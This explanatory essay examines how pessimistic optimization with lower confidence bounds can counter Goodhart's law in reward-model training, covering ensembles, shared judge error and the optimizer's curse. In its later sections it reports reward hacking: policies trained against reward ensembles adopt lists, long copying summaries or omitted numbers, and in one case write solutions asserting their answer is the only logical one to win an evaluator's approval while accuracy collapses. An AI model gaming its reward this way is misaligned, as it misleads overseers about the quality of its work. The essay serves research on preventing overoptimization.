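# Which kinds of Goodhart failure pessimistic optimization can address

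## Proxies, Goodhart's law and lower confidence bounds

Pessimistic optimization is a rule for choosing among options of uncertain value. The chooser takes a score for each option, subtracts an allowance for how wrong that score might be, and picks the option with the highest result. The rule comes from the study of decisions based on limited data, and researchers have more recently applied it to language models, where the score comes from a learned model of human judgement. They hope it will protect against Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its connection with the thing it measured once somebody optimizes it. But Goodhart's law covers several different failures, and subtracting for uncertainty may not help with all of them.

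Suppose a basketball coach has to pick players from a long list of strangers and knows only their heights. The true goal, V(x), is candidate x's contribution on court, say in points per game, which the coach cannot observe before picking. The proxy, U(x), is the number of points the coach expects from x, using a rule of thumb based on height. The proxy error is U(x) − V(x). If the rule of thumb gives a candidate 14 points and he would really score 9, the proxy error is +5, meaning the proxy overstates his contribution by 5 points. Positive errors matter most because they are more common among candidates chosen for high values of U than among candidates chosen at random.

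Training a language model on human feedback has the same structure. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single number. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes this pipeline. Here x is an answer, U(x) is the reward model's score, and V(x) is the quality people actually want.

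Best-of-N sampling is a simpler use of a reward model that leaves the language model unchanged. The language model produces N candidate answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N means harder optimization of U. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tried this with a small open model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where V(x) is whether the answer is correct. As N grew, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512.

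### Goodhart's remark and the four mechanisms

Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, stated what is now called Goodhart's law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to set policy using measures of the money stock, and each had picked the measure with the most stable past relationship to national income and inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. Goodhart concluded that a statistical pattern that has held so far "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he described the line as a throwaway joke, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known version, that a measure which becomes a target is no longer a good measure,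 is Marilyn Strathern's 1997 rewording.

The remark gives no mechanism. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed four mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave each a more formal model. Basketball can illustrate all four.

In *regressional Goodhart*, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise in the proxy. If the proxy U(x) is the true value V(x) plus random error, the option with the highest U probably has a high V, but U probably overstates it. The tallest candidate on the coach's list is likely to be a decent player but unlikely to be the best, since height doesn't measure speed or skill.

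*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimization moves into a region where the learned relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a rule of thumb that predicts basketball ability from height, based on ordinary players, would rate Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, above everyone who has ever played. But his height was due to a pituitary disorder, and he wore leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet.

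*Causal Goodhart* occurs when acting to change the proxy fails to change the goal, because the correlation between them does not hold under that action. For example, a basketball team that notices the advantage of height and buys its players high-heeled shoes will increase their measured height without improving their play.

*Adversarial Goodhart* occurs when an agent with a different goal exploits the use of a proxy for selection. For example, a candidate who learns that scouts sort by height adds five centimetres to his listed height. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) say in *Embedded Agency* that this is how people most often interpret Goodhart's law.

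The four often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge, and the boundaries between them are open to dispute. Demski and Garrabrant also suggest a rough order in which they appear as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. If that is even approximately right, we can infer little about how a proxy will behave under strong optimization from its good behavior under gentle optimization, because the later failures may not show up in the early data.

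### Selecting an option and changing one

Causal Goodhart depends on the distinction between selecting from candidates as they are and changing them. Manheim and Garrabrant model selection with a threshold. The regulator, their word for whoever does the optimizing, admits every state of the world whose measured score is at least c. A coach who invites everyone over two metres tall is selecting in this way. The invitation doesn't change anyone's height, so whatever connects height with good play in the general population still connects them among the invited players. Selection alone can still cause regressional Goodhart, through noise, and extremal Goodhart, through extreme cases.

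The coach can instead *intervene* and change a candidate's score. Statisticians write E[V | U = u] for the average value of the options that happen to have score u, and E[V | do(U = u)] for the average value after somebody has set the score to u. The two averages need not be equal.

Suppose the rule of thumb adds 0.3 points for every centimetre, and that this is correct on average for players at their natural height. Replacing a player of 200 cm with one of 205 cm then raises U by 1.5 and, on average, raises V by 1.5. Putting the first player in five-centimetre heels also raises U by 1.5, but his V stays the same or drops, so his proxy error grows by at least 1.5. Both changes give the same score, so someone who looks only at the score cannot tell them apart.

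This also gives a test for the causal variant, which disappears if the chooser only finds options with high scores and does not produce those scores. By that test, best-of-N sampling is selection, since scoring 512 drafts does not change any of them, while rewriting a draft to raise its score is intervention. For example, Yu and colleagues note that reward models are known to favour certain formatting, so adding that formatting to a wrong answer raises U but leaves the answer wrong.

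Manheim and Garrabrant also observe that causal Goodhart doesn't require uncertainty, or even a mistaken view of how things stood before the action. In their example, a regulator uses a sound model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but building enough of them in one place changes the wind. This looks like a problem for pessimism, a method whose only input is uncertainty about the score.

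### Greedy and pessimistic choice

Greedy optimization picks the option with the highest U(x). Pessimistic optimization picks the option with the highest lower confidence bound (LCB):

LCB(x) = U(x) − b(x).

The width b(x) allows for error and is meant to be large enough that V(x) lies above the bound with high probability. In practice, b(x) is often an uncertainty estimate multiplied by a number λ, which sets the degree of caution. When λ = 0, nothing is subtracted and the rule is greedy again.

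Suppose one question has two answers: A scores 10 with width 1, and B scores 12 with width 4. The greedy rule picks B. The pessimistic rule picks A, because A's lower bound is 10 − 1 = 9 and B's is 12 − 4 = 8.

The choice switches because B's score is 2 higher than A's, but its width is 3 larger. If we treat the widths 1 and 4 as the uncertainty estimates and let λ vary, the bounds are 10 − λ and 12 − 4λ, which cross at λ = 2/3. Below that value, B still has the higher bound and is chosen. Only differences in width between options can change the decision, so adding 100 to both widths would lower both bounds equally and leave the choice unchanged.

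Whether A is the better choice depends on what one wants. Suppose the coverage condition holds, meaning that no option's proxy error is larger in size than its width. Then V(A) lies between 9 and 11, and V(B) lies between 8 and 16. A has the higher guaranteed minimum, but B has the higher midpoint, and if B's true value is 16, the pessimist has given up at least 5 by choosing A. Pessimism therefore guarantees a minimum value only if the coverage condition holds, and it sometimes gives up a good deal of value to do so.

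For reward models, developers commonly estimate the widths with an ensemble. They train several reward models separately and treat disagreement about an answer as a sign of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues compare three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, which ignores the disagreement; taking the lowest score; and taking the mean minus λ times the variance, which is the lower confidence bound above with the variance as the uncertainty estimate.

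They show that all three approximate, or are limiting cases of, a single formula, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where r is the uncertain reward. The formula can be read as a game in which an imaginary opponent may replace the believed distribution of rewards with a more pessimistic one, but is penalized for departing from the original. β sets the size of the penalty, so the formula approaches the mean reward when β is very large and the lowest reward when β is near zero. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces exactly to the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

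These rules can disagree, even on the small example. Suppose three reward models score A at 9, 10 and 11, and B at 10, 12 and 14. The means are 10 and 12 and the sample variances are 1 and 4, so λ = 1 gives the same widths as before.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (greedy) | 10 | 12 | B |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 1 | 9 | 8 | A |
| Lowest score | 9 | 10 | B |
| Full formula, β = 1/2 | 9.5 | 10.5 | B |

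The variance rule differs from the others. It gives B a value of 8, although none of the three reward models scored B below 10. This is too cautious, a problem that Hahami and colleagues also note with strong penalties. Pessimistic rules can therefore favor different options, depending on how the width converts disagreement among the reward models into an amount to subtract.

### Where the method comes from

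These ideas come from the multi-armed bandit problem, which models a gambler who faces several slot machines (arms) with unknown average payouts. A gambler who can keep playing does well to be optimistic, adding a bonus to the estimated payout of any arm that is still uncertain. Trying such an arm either brings a gain or reveals within a few plays that the arm is bad.

In offline reinforcement learning, a system has to learn a course of action from a fixed set of past records and can't test uncertain options. For this reason, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents pessimism as an inversion of the optimistic strategy. The algorithm lowers its estimates where data are scarce, even though the true value there might be high. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, got their penalty by flipping the sign of the exploration bonus.

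Their bandit illustration shows why lower confidence bounds are attractive. If single payouts have a standard deviation of 1, the average of n payouts has a standard deviation of 1/√n. An estimate from 100 records is therefore good to about 0.1, and an estimate from one record is good to about 1. Suppose the first arm has 100 records and averages 0.5, while the second is worthless but happened to pay 1.5 on its only play. The greedy rule picks the worthless arm because that arm has so few records. Subtracting 2/√n from each average gives lower bounds of 0.3 and −0.5, so choosing by lower bound picks the good arm. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) reached a similar conclusion about greedy methods in general in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. To guarantee a nearly optimal choice, greedy methods may need data that are informative about every course of action,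 while pessimistic methods can give that guarantee without such data.

Pessimism is not always the best use of fixed data. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied bandit rules that add α/√n to each arm's average, with α negative for pessimism, zero for greed and positive for optimism. All three do about equally well in the worst case, but their results differ on particular problems. Pessimism does well when the data cover at least one good arm thoroughly. When the data cover only the bad arms, the pessimistic rule chooses one of them, while the optimistic rule chooses a better arm. Their case for pessimism is that the first situation is more common when there are many arms.

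*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) applies the same penalty to rewards learned from people's choices. It finds the width of the confidence bound harder to construct in this setting, because errors in the learned reward carry over into the planning. Later work applied pessimism directly to scored answers. For best-of-N sampling, Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and use its prediction error on a new answer as the uncertainty estimate. The network predicts the features of atypical answers poorly, so those answers get lower scores.

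Few records, disagreement between reward models and poor prediction are all signs that a score *might* be wrong, but none of them measures the proxy error itself. Suppose all three reward models in the table scored B 4 points too high, perhaps because they all reward a confident tone. That shared error would not change their disagreement. If their scores for B had also been close together, the width would have been small, and the pessimist would still have picked B. Pessimism improves on greedy choice only if it subtracts most from the options that the proxy overrates. Whether it helps with each of the four mechanisms therefore depends on whether the width is large where the proxy overstates.

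## When a lower bound protects the choice, and which errors it cannot see

If the widths are large enough, a short argument limits how much a pessimist can lose. The coverage condition requires that |U(x) − V(x)| ≤ b(x) for every option x under consideration. Let p be the option with the highest lower confidence bound, and let x be any option the chooser might have taken instead. Then

V(p) ≥ U(p) − b(p) ≥ U(x) − b(x) ≥ V(x) − 2b(x).

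The left inequality holds because the proxy overstates p by at most b(p), and the middle one holds because no option has a higher lower bound than p. The right one holds because the proxy understates x by at most b(x), so U(x) ≥ V(x) − b(x), and subtracting the width from both sides gives U(x) − b(x) ≥ V(x) − 2b(x). Rearranging the whole chain gives V(x) − V(p) ≤ 2b(x), so compared with any option x, the pessimist loses at most twice x's width.

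A greedy chooser picks g, the option with the highest proxy score. Similar steps give

V(g) ≥ U(g) − b(g) ≥ U(x) − b(g) ≥ V(x) − b(x) − b(g),

so the greedy loss is at most b(x) + b(g).

The pessimist's limit depends only on how well the data describe x, which may be the best option on the list. The greedy limit also depends on how well the data describe g, and the greedy rule does not keep b(g) small. If anything, the rule favors options with large widths, because under the coverage condition only those can score far above their true value.

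To see the effect, take the answers A and B from before and add a third answer, C, which the data barely describe.

| Answer | Score | Width | Lower bound | Range of true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 to 11 |
| B | 12 | 4 | 8 | 8 to 16 |
| C | 13 | 12 | 1 | 1 to 25 |

The pessimist still picks A, but the greedy chooser now picks C, which may be worth only 1 when A is worth 11. That loss of 10 is within the greedy limit of 1 + 12 = 13. Adding one badly understood answer has exposed the greedy chooser, but not the pessimist, to a large loss against a well-understood answer.

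The pessimist can still miss a much better option. If C is really worth 25, he gives up as much as 16 by choosing A, which is within his limit of 2 × 12 = 24 on losses to C. His guarantee of doing nearly as well as another option is useful only when that option has a small width. His worst-case loss can also be larger than the greedy chooser's. With only A and B on the list, the greedy choice of B can lose at most 3 to A, while the pessimistic choice of A can lose 7 to B. The case for pessimism is stronger when the list is long, since a long list is likely to contain some badly understood options with high scores, and the greedy chooser will pick one of them.

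The derivation uses only half of the coverage condition at each option. The proxy must not overstate the value of p, or understate the value of x, by more than the width at that option. Because nobody knows in advance which option will win, the limit on overstatement has to hold for every option that could. A single exception voids the guarantee. Suppose a fourth answer, D, scores 15 with width 1 but is worth nothing. Its lower bound is 14, so the pessimist and the greedy chooser both pick it.

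### The result in offline reinforcement learning

The argument above is a one-step version of a theorem that Jin and colleagues proved for offline reinforcement learning, where a system takes a sequence of actions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. They call a set of widths an *uncertainty quantifier* if, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the data, the widths cover the estimation error for every situation, action and step. Their pessimistic algorithm then loses at most twice the expected sum of the widths along the path that the best course of action would follow, regardless of the widths on other paths.

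Jin and colleagues also split the loss of any such algorithm into three parts. *Intrinsic uncertainty* arises because the data may contain little information about the best path. *Spurious correlation* arises because the algorithm uses the same data to estimate values and to choose, so an action that did well by luck in the data gets a higher estimate and is more likely to be chosen. *Optimization error* is zero if the algorithm picks the action with the highest estimate. Pessimism removes the loss from spurious correlation. No method can remove the intrinsic uncertainty, and for a class of problems with linear structure they prove that their guarantee is the best possible, up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

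The theorem attracted attention because it does not assume that the data cover every action well. It does assume that the recorded rewards come from the same process that will reward the system later. This assumption is harmless in a laboratory problem, but it is strong when the records are human judgements of answers and V(x) is the quality people would want on reflection, because the judges may share a bias.

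The factor of two is also a reason to keep widths small, since every unnecessary unit of width at the best option adds two units to the loss that the guarantee allows. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares widths based on the largest possible range of outcomes with widths based on the variance in the data. Suppose payouts can range from 0 to 10 but have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 records, and leaving out constants and smaller terms, the range gives a width of 10/√100 = 1 and the variance gives 1/√100 = 0.1. Both widths satisfy the coverage condition, but the smaller one lowers the limit on the loss from 2 to 0.2.

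### Where the width comes from

For a slot machine, the width of the confidence interval follows from the number of plays. A reward model scores answers that nobody has scored before, so developers have no count to use and need another way to judge how far to trust the score.

The most common uncertainty estimate is ensemble disagreement. It is simple to compute but imprecise when the ensemble is small. Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of a variance estimated from K members as √(2/(K − 1)), which is about 71% for five members. If the true variance of an answer's scores is 4, an estimate of 1.2 or 6.8 would not be unusual. A chooser who subtracts λ times the estimated variance from the answer's score is therefore applying a noisy penalty to a score that is also noisy.

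Another source is a *Bayesian last layer*. A reward model typically turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, its features φ, and then computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the length of this list for several language models; for LLaMA 7B it is 4,096. The Bayesian method keeps the features fixed and treats the weights as uncertain, which gives a normal distribution over the score of any answer. Jin and colleagues use a width of the same form in their linear setting:

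b(x) = λ √(φᵀ M⁻¹ φ),

where M is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all the records. The width is small if the records contain many cases with similar features. For example, suppose there are two features, and 99 records have the first feature and not the second. Then M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. An answer with only the first feature has width λ/√100 = 0.1λ, and an answer with only the second has width λ, ten times as large.

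Hahami and colleagues find this approach attractive because it needs only one pass through the network and the variance rule is exact when the distribution is normal. But the approach's guarantee holds only if the true value is a weighted sum of the features. Two answers with the same features get the same score and width, even if one is right and the other is wrong.

For best-of-N sampling, Yu and colleagues use the error in predicting an answer's features, which is likewise a measure of how unfamiliar the answer is. Unfamiliarity is often a good reason for doubt, but it is not the same as the proxy error, since a reward model can be right about an unusual answer and wrong about a common one.

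All these widths must also be *calibrated*, meaning that the estimated uncertainty matches the size of the errors. Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual training method records a win whether 51% or 99% of people preferred the answer, so the reward model loses the information about which comparisons were close. They suggest training on the percentages instead, with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

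### Combining an ensemble's scores

The three rules compared earlier (the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance) come from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Hahami and colleagues expand the formula that links them, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], as a series:

μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Here μ is the mean of the scores, σ² is their variance, and κ₃ measures how lopsided they are. The variance rule keeps only the first two terms, so it ignores lopsidedness.

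The choice of rule matters most when a few reward models disagree sharply with the rest. Suppose ten reward models score two answers. Eight give the suspect answer 10 and two give it 0, while all ten give its rival 7. The suspect answer wins 8 to 7 under the mean but loses 7 to 0 under the minimum. It also loses under the variance rule with λ = 1, which scores it at about −9.8, far below any individual model's score. The full formula with β = 1/2 scores it at 0.8.

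The minimum protects the chooser if, for each answer, at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. The lowest score is then a lower bound on the true reward, however wrong the other members are. The mean does not give this protection, because a single member that overestimates an answer by enough can give it the highest mean score.

Taking the minimum across reward models can go wrong when their scores have different zero points. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so the training data fix only the differences between scores. One model may score two answers at 1 and 2 while another, equally good, scores them at 101 and 102. The minimum would then always come from the first model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty during training that pulls the scores for each pair towards a sum of zero. *Provably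 avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies a related correction to direct preference optimization, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and calculates each answer's reward from how much more probable training has made it. Before taking the minimum, the algorithm adjusts each ensemble member's rewards using other answers to the same prompt, so that all members have a common zero.

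### The error that leaves no disagreement

The minimum fails when every member overestimates the same answer, and so does every other rule based on the members' scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out why. They consider J judges, which may be reward models or language models asked to grade answers. In the simplest version of their model, judge j's score for option x is

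Uⱼ(x) = V(x) + c(x) + uⱼ(x),

where c(x) is the shared error and uⱼ(x) is the judge-specific error. Both average to zero over the options. A bias that adds 4 points to everything would leave every choice as it was, so only shared error that varies from option to option matters here.

If the judge-specific errors are independent of each other and of c, then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

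expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) Var(u),

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. Adding judges shrinks the judge-specific part of the error and leaves the shared part untouched. Disagreement contains only the judge-specific part. A width based on disagreement therefore allows for the error that averaging has already reduced, and leaves out the error that averaging can't reduce.

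Two ensembles of five judges show how badly this can mislead.

| Ensemble | Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the mean score's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Similar judges | 4 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 0.4 |

The similar judges have about four times the error variance but a tenth of the disagreement, so someone who took low disagreement as a sign of reliability would trust the worse ensemble.

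Could a cleverer statistic recover the shared error from the scores? Afrin and Shihab prove that none can. Take any function h(x) that averages to zero over the options. Now compare the actual world with another in which the true value of each option is V(x) + h(x) and every judge's error is smaller by h(x). Judge j's score in the other world is

[V(x) + h(x)] + [c(x) + uⱼ(x) − h(x)] = V(x) + c(x) + uⱼ(x),

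which is the score in the actual world. All the scores are the same, so anything computed from them is the same too, including their mean, minimum and variance. But the shared error is c(x) in one world and c(x) − h(x) in the other. The scores alone cannot tell us which world we are in.

Suppose five judges score answer A at 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, and answer B at 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10. In one world, A is worth 7 and B is worth 9, so the judges are right on average. In the other, A is worth 9 and B is worth 7, so h is +2 for A and −2 for B. Every aggregation rule picks the same answer in both worlds because the scores are the same, so it must be wrong in one of them. The rules above all pick B, which is wrong in the second world. We also cannot check from the scores alone whether a given width satisfies the coverage condition, because that requires knowing how far the mean score is from V(x).

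It's fair to object that most choices of h are far-fetched. When answers are chosen at random, five competent judges who agree that B is better are usually right, and the reversed world deserves less credence. But optimization searches for high scores, so it can select an answer that all the judges overrate. Liu and colleagues make the general point that the error that matters is the one at the option the optimizer selects, and a reward model can be badly wrong there even if it is accurate on average over the comparisons in its data. The objection also depends on the assumption that the judges are rarely wrong together, and the proof requires that this assumption come from somewhere other than their scores.

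This limit applies to widths computed only from the scores. A Bayesian last layer also uses the features of past records, so it can assign a large width to a strange answer even when all the judges agree on it. But it does not reveal h either. If the people who supplied the comparisons preferred a confident tone, confident answers would be common in the data, so their widths would be small and the shared error would remain.

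### How many judges an ensemble is worth

We can express the loss from shared error as an *effective ensemble size*, the number of independent judges whose mean would be equally accurate. If the judges' errors all have variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the effective size is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

For five judges with a correlation of 0.6, the effective size is 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation helps little, because the effective size approaches 1/ρ as J grows, which is about 1.7 here.

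The same correlation makes the ensemble look more accurate than it is. With ρ = 0.6, the mean of five scores has an error variance of σ²/1.47 = 0.68σ², a standard deviation of 0.82σ. A developer who assumes independence would estimate that standard deviation from the spread of the scores, which reflects only the uncorrelated part of the errors, 0.4σ². Dividing by five gives a variance of 0.08σ² and a standard deviation of 0.28σ, so the width is about a third of what it should be.

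Measured correlations are in this region. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labelled about a thousand items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. That makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.07 to 2.31. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. In about half of those 51 cases, the judges wrongly reported a contradiction, although that label was correct for only 16.5% of all items. A chooser who trusted unanimous verdicts more would have given these items extra credit.

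Afrin and Shihab found an effective size of about 1.5 for panels of four reward models. In a separate test, they compared six rules for combining five judges. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each GSM8K mathematics problem, and each rule picked one. On 120 test problems, the plain mean picked a correct solution 10.0% of the time, and the minimum and the uncertainty-penalized mean each did so 10.8% of the time, a difference of one problem. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The language model solved only 3% of the problems on a typical try, so this is a poor test of small differences. Still, if most of the remaining error is shared, one would expect averaging to bring a modest gain and subtracting for disagreement to add little to it, as happened here.

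If the width is a third of the right size, tripling λ helps to the extent that shared error is large on the same options where disagreement is large. That may often be so, because an answer unlike anything in the training data could both divide the judges and mislead them all. But when the judges agree exactly on an answer, the width is zero, and raising λ leaves it at zero even if they are all wrong. Experiments are needed to measure how often optimization finds such answers.

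### Ensembles under optimization

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the most informative early experiment, varying how much the members of an ensemble had in common. Reward models learn first from a large body of general text (pretraining) and then from a smaller set of labelled data, such as human comparisons of answers (fine-tuning). The researchers pretrained five networks at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each network five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries consistent with their source.

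The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For the largest size on the Reddit task, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time on both the Reddit and the assistant task. Models that shared a pretraining seed with the model doing the picking scored its picks higher than models from other seeds did. The five models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network therefore shared many of the same errors, some of which came from pretraining.

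Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds therefore did better. On the Reddit task with the largest models, best-of-N sampling with a single reward model beat the original model's outputs 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models from the same pretraining seed raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different seeds raised it to 90%. How the scores were combined mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, the minimum was generally worse, and the more cautious rules were slightly ahead only with smaller models on the Reddit task.

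A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so it could share the errors of the smaller models in the ensemble and fail to detect them. When Eisenstein and colleagues replaced it with a separate language model that had not seen those data, they found more cases in which further training made the outputs worse.

They then looked for habits that the language model had learned because they raised its reward, and found five that persisted even when the reward came from an ensemble of models with different pretraining seeds. In the assistant data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original post. Summaries trained for consistency with the source became shorter and left out numbers,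 which reduces the chance of a factual error. In each case, the reward models had learned to associate a surface feature with quality, and the language model pushed that feature far beyond anything in the data.

These results are evidence for shared error, but they don't show directly that pessimism would have failed, because the ensemble in this part of the study averaged its members' scores. When the researchers trained a language model against each of the five members alone, only three produced the same high rate of lists. The other two might have scored lists lower, and taking the minimum might then have discouraged lists. But Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that all the members rated these habits as improvements. If so, the spread of scores would have given little warning. The models are also small by present standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

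A more recent experiment produced a similar failure with a more varied ensemble. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on GSM8K without using the correct answers. The reward for each solution was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. But after much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model's solutions had begun to repeat the final answer and state that no other conclusion was logical, and the evaluator tended to rate them as correct.

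They next tried an ensemble of four evaluators, made up of the model itself and three fixed models from different developers. These had far less in common than networks that differ only in their random seed. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy on GSM8K again fell after an early improvement while the reward kept rising. The language model had found forms of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed but that led to wrong answers.

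This run did not subtract anything for disagreement, but averaging logarithms still made its reward cautious, because it heavily penalizes an answer that even one evaluator rates as very unlikely to be correct. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and one gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, while averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of 0.29. An answer that all four rate at 0.5 would therefore score lower than "Yes" under the ordinary average but higher under the logarithms. The run collapsed even though one very low rating could have outweighed three high ones. One of the four evaluators was the model in training, so the ensemble was not fully independent of the answers it judged. A stricter rule, such as taking the minimum, might have delayed the decline.

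Information from outside the ensemble largely prevented the collapse. When Rentschler and Roberts used a single evaluator and included the correct answer in its instructions for 1% of the training problems, accuracy declined only slightly over the same long training.

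## Regressional Goodhart and selection for noise

In regressional Goodhart, noise raises some scores and lowers others, and the highest score is probably one that it raised. A lower confidence bound subtracts something from each score, which can correct the forecast of how good the winner is, but with plain noise it often doesn't change which option wins.

### The noise model

Suppose each option x has a score U(x) = V(x) + e(x), where V(x) is its true value and the noise e(x) averages zero and is independent of V(x). The true values of the options have mean m and variance Var(V). To forecast V for an option with score u, we can start from the mean and move a fraction k of the way towards the score, which gives m + k(u − m).

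The best k leaves a forecast error, V − m − k(U − m), that is uncorrelated with U. Otherwise the score would still hold usable information about the error. Because the noise is independent of V, the covariance of V with U is Var(V), and the variance of U is Var(V) + Var(e). The covariance of the forecast error with U is therefore Var(V) − k(Var(V) + Var(e)), which is zero when

k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e)).

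If V and e follow normal distributions, a forecast error that is uncorrelated with U is also independent of U, so it averages zero at every score. Hence

E[V | U = u] = m + k(u − m).

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls every score towards the mean. Suppose the candidates on the coach's list average 5 points per game with a variance of 4, and his rule of thumb has noise with a variance of 4. Then k = 4/8 = 0.5, and the forecast for a candidate who scores 13 is 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 9.

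*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to model regressional Goodhart in reward models, and proves that it also holds approximately when the noise is not normal but stays within a small range. Vaeth (2025) shows that for a broad class of symmetric distributions, not just the normal, a less precise signal leaves the forecast closer to the prior mean.

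Since k is positive, a higher score always means a higher forecast. If noise of this kind were the only problem, harder optimization would bring smaller gains than the proxy predicted, but it would never make the outcome worse. Gao and colleagues, however, saw the true reward fall under strong optimization, and they concluded that either the noise violated the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was present. Under their simplifying assumptions, retraining the reward model on new human comparisons during optimization reduces the later fall but does not change the regressional loss.

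### The optimizer's curse

The same problem arises in decision analysis when an analyst estimates the value of several investments and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the recommended investment will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post on their paper, quotes a textbook calculation for 30 options, where the average disappointment is about 2. Each estimate is as accurate as before, but with more options there are more chances for one to be far too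 high.

Smith and Winkler also simulated the case where the true values differ. Their published figures for disappointment were too low because of an error in the simulation. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects them. The table gives some of the corrected figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
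|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

How much a chooser overestimates the winner is separate from how much he loses by choosing it. The disappointment is largest when the gap is zero, but then all three options are worth the same, so no choice can be a mistake.

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking the estimates and then choosing by the shrunken values. An unbiased estimate is right on average over many estimates of the same option. But someone choosing between options knows only their estimates, not their true values, and so needs a forecast that is right on average over the options that received a given estimate. The shrinkage formula supplies such a forecast if its assumptions are correct. Choosing by the estimates then cannot introduce a bias, because the forecast already takes them into account.

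Readers of the forum post objected that the remedy needs a *prior*, the chooser's belief about the distribution of true values before seeing the scores, and that it isn't obvious where to get one. A common answer is to estimate the prior from the options themselves. Since Var(U) = Var(V) + Var(e), someone who knows how noisy the scores are can subtract the noise variance from the variance of the scores to estimate Var(V). This is a simple form of *hierarchical* Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, finds hierarchical analysis both in Smith and Winkler's paper and in one the blogger published a year after it.

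### Equal noise leaves the choice alone

If the scores are equally noisy for every option, the pessimist subtracts the same width from each. Only differences in width can change his decision, so he ranks the options exactly as the greedy chooser does, however large the width is.

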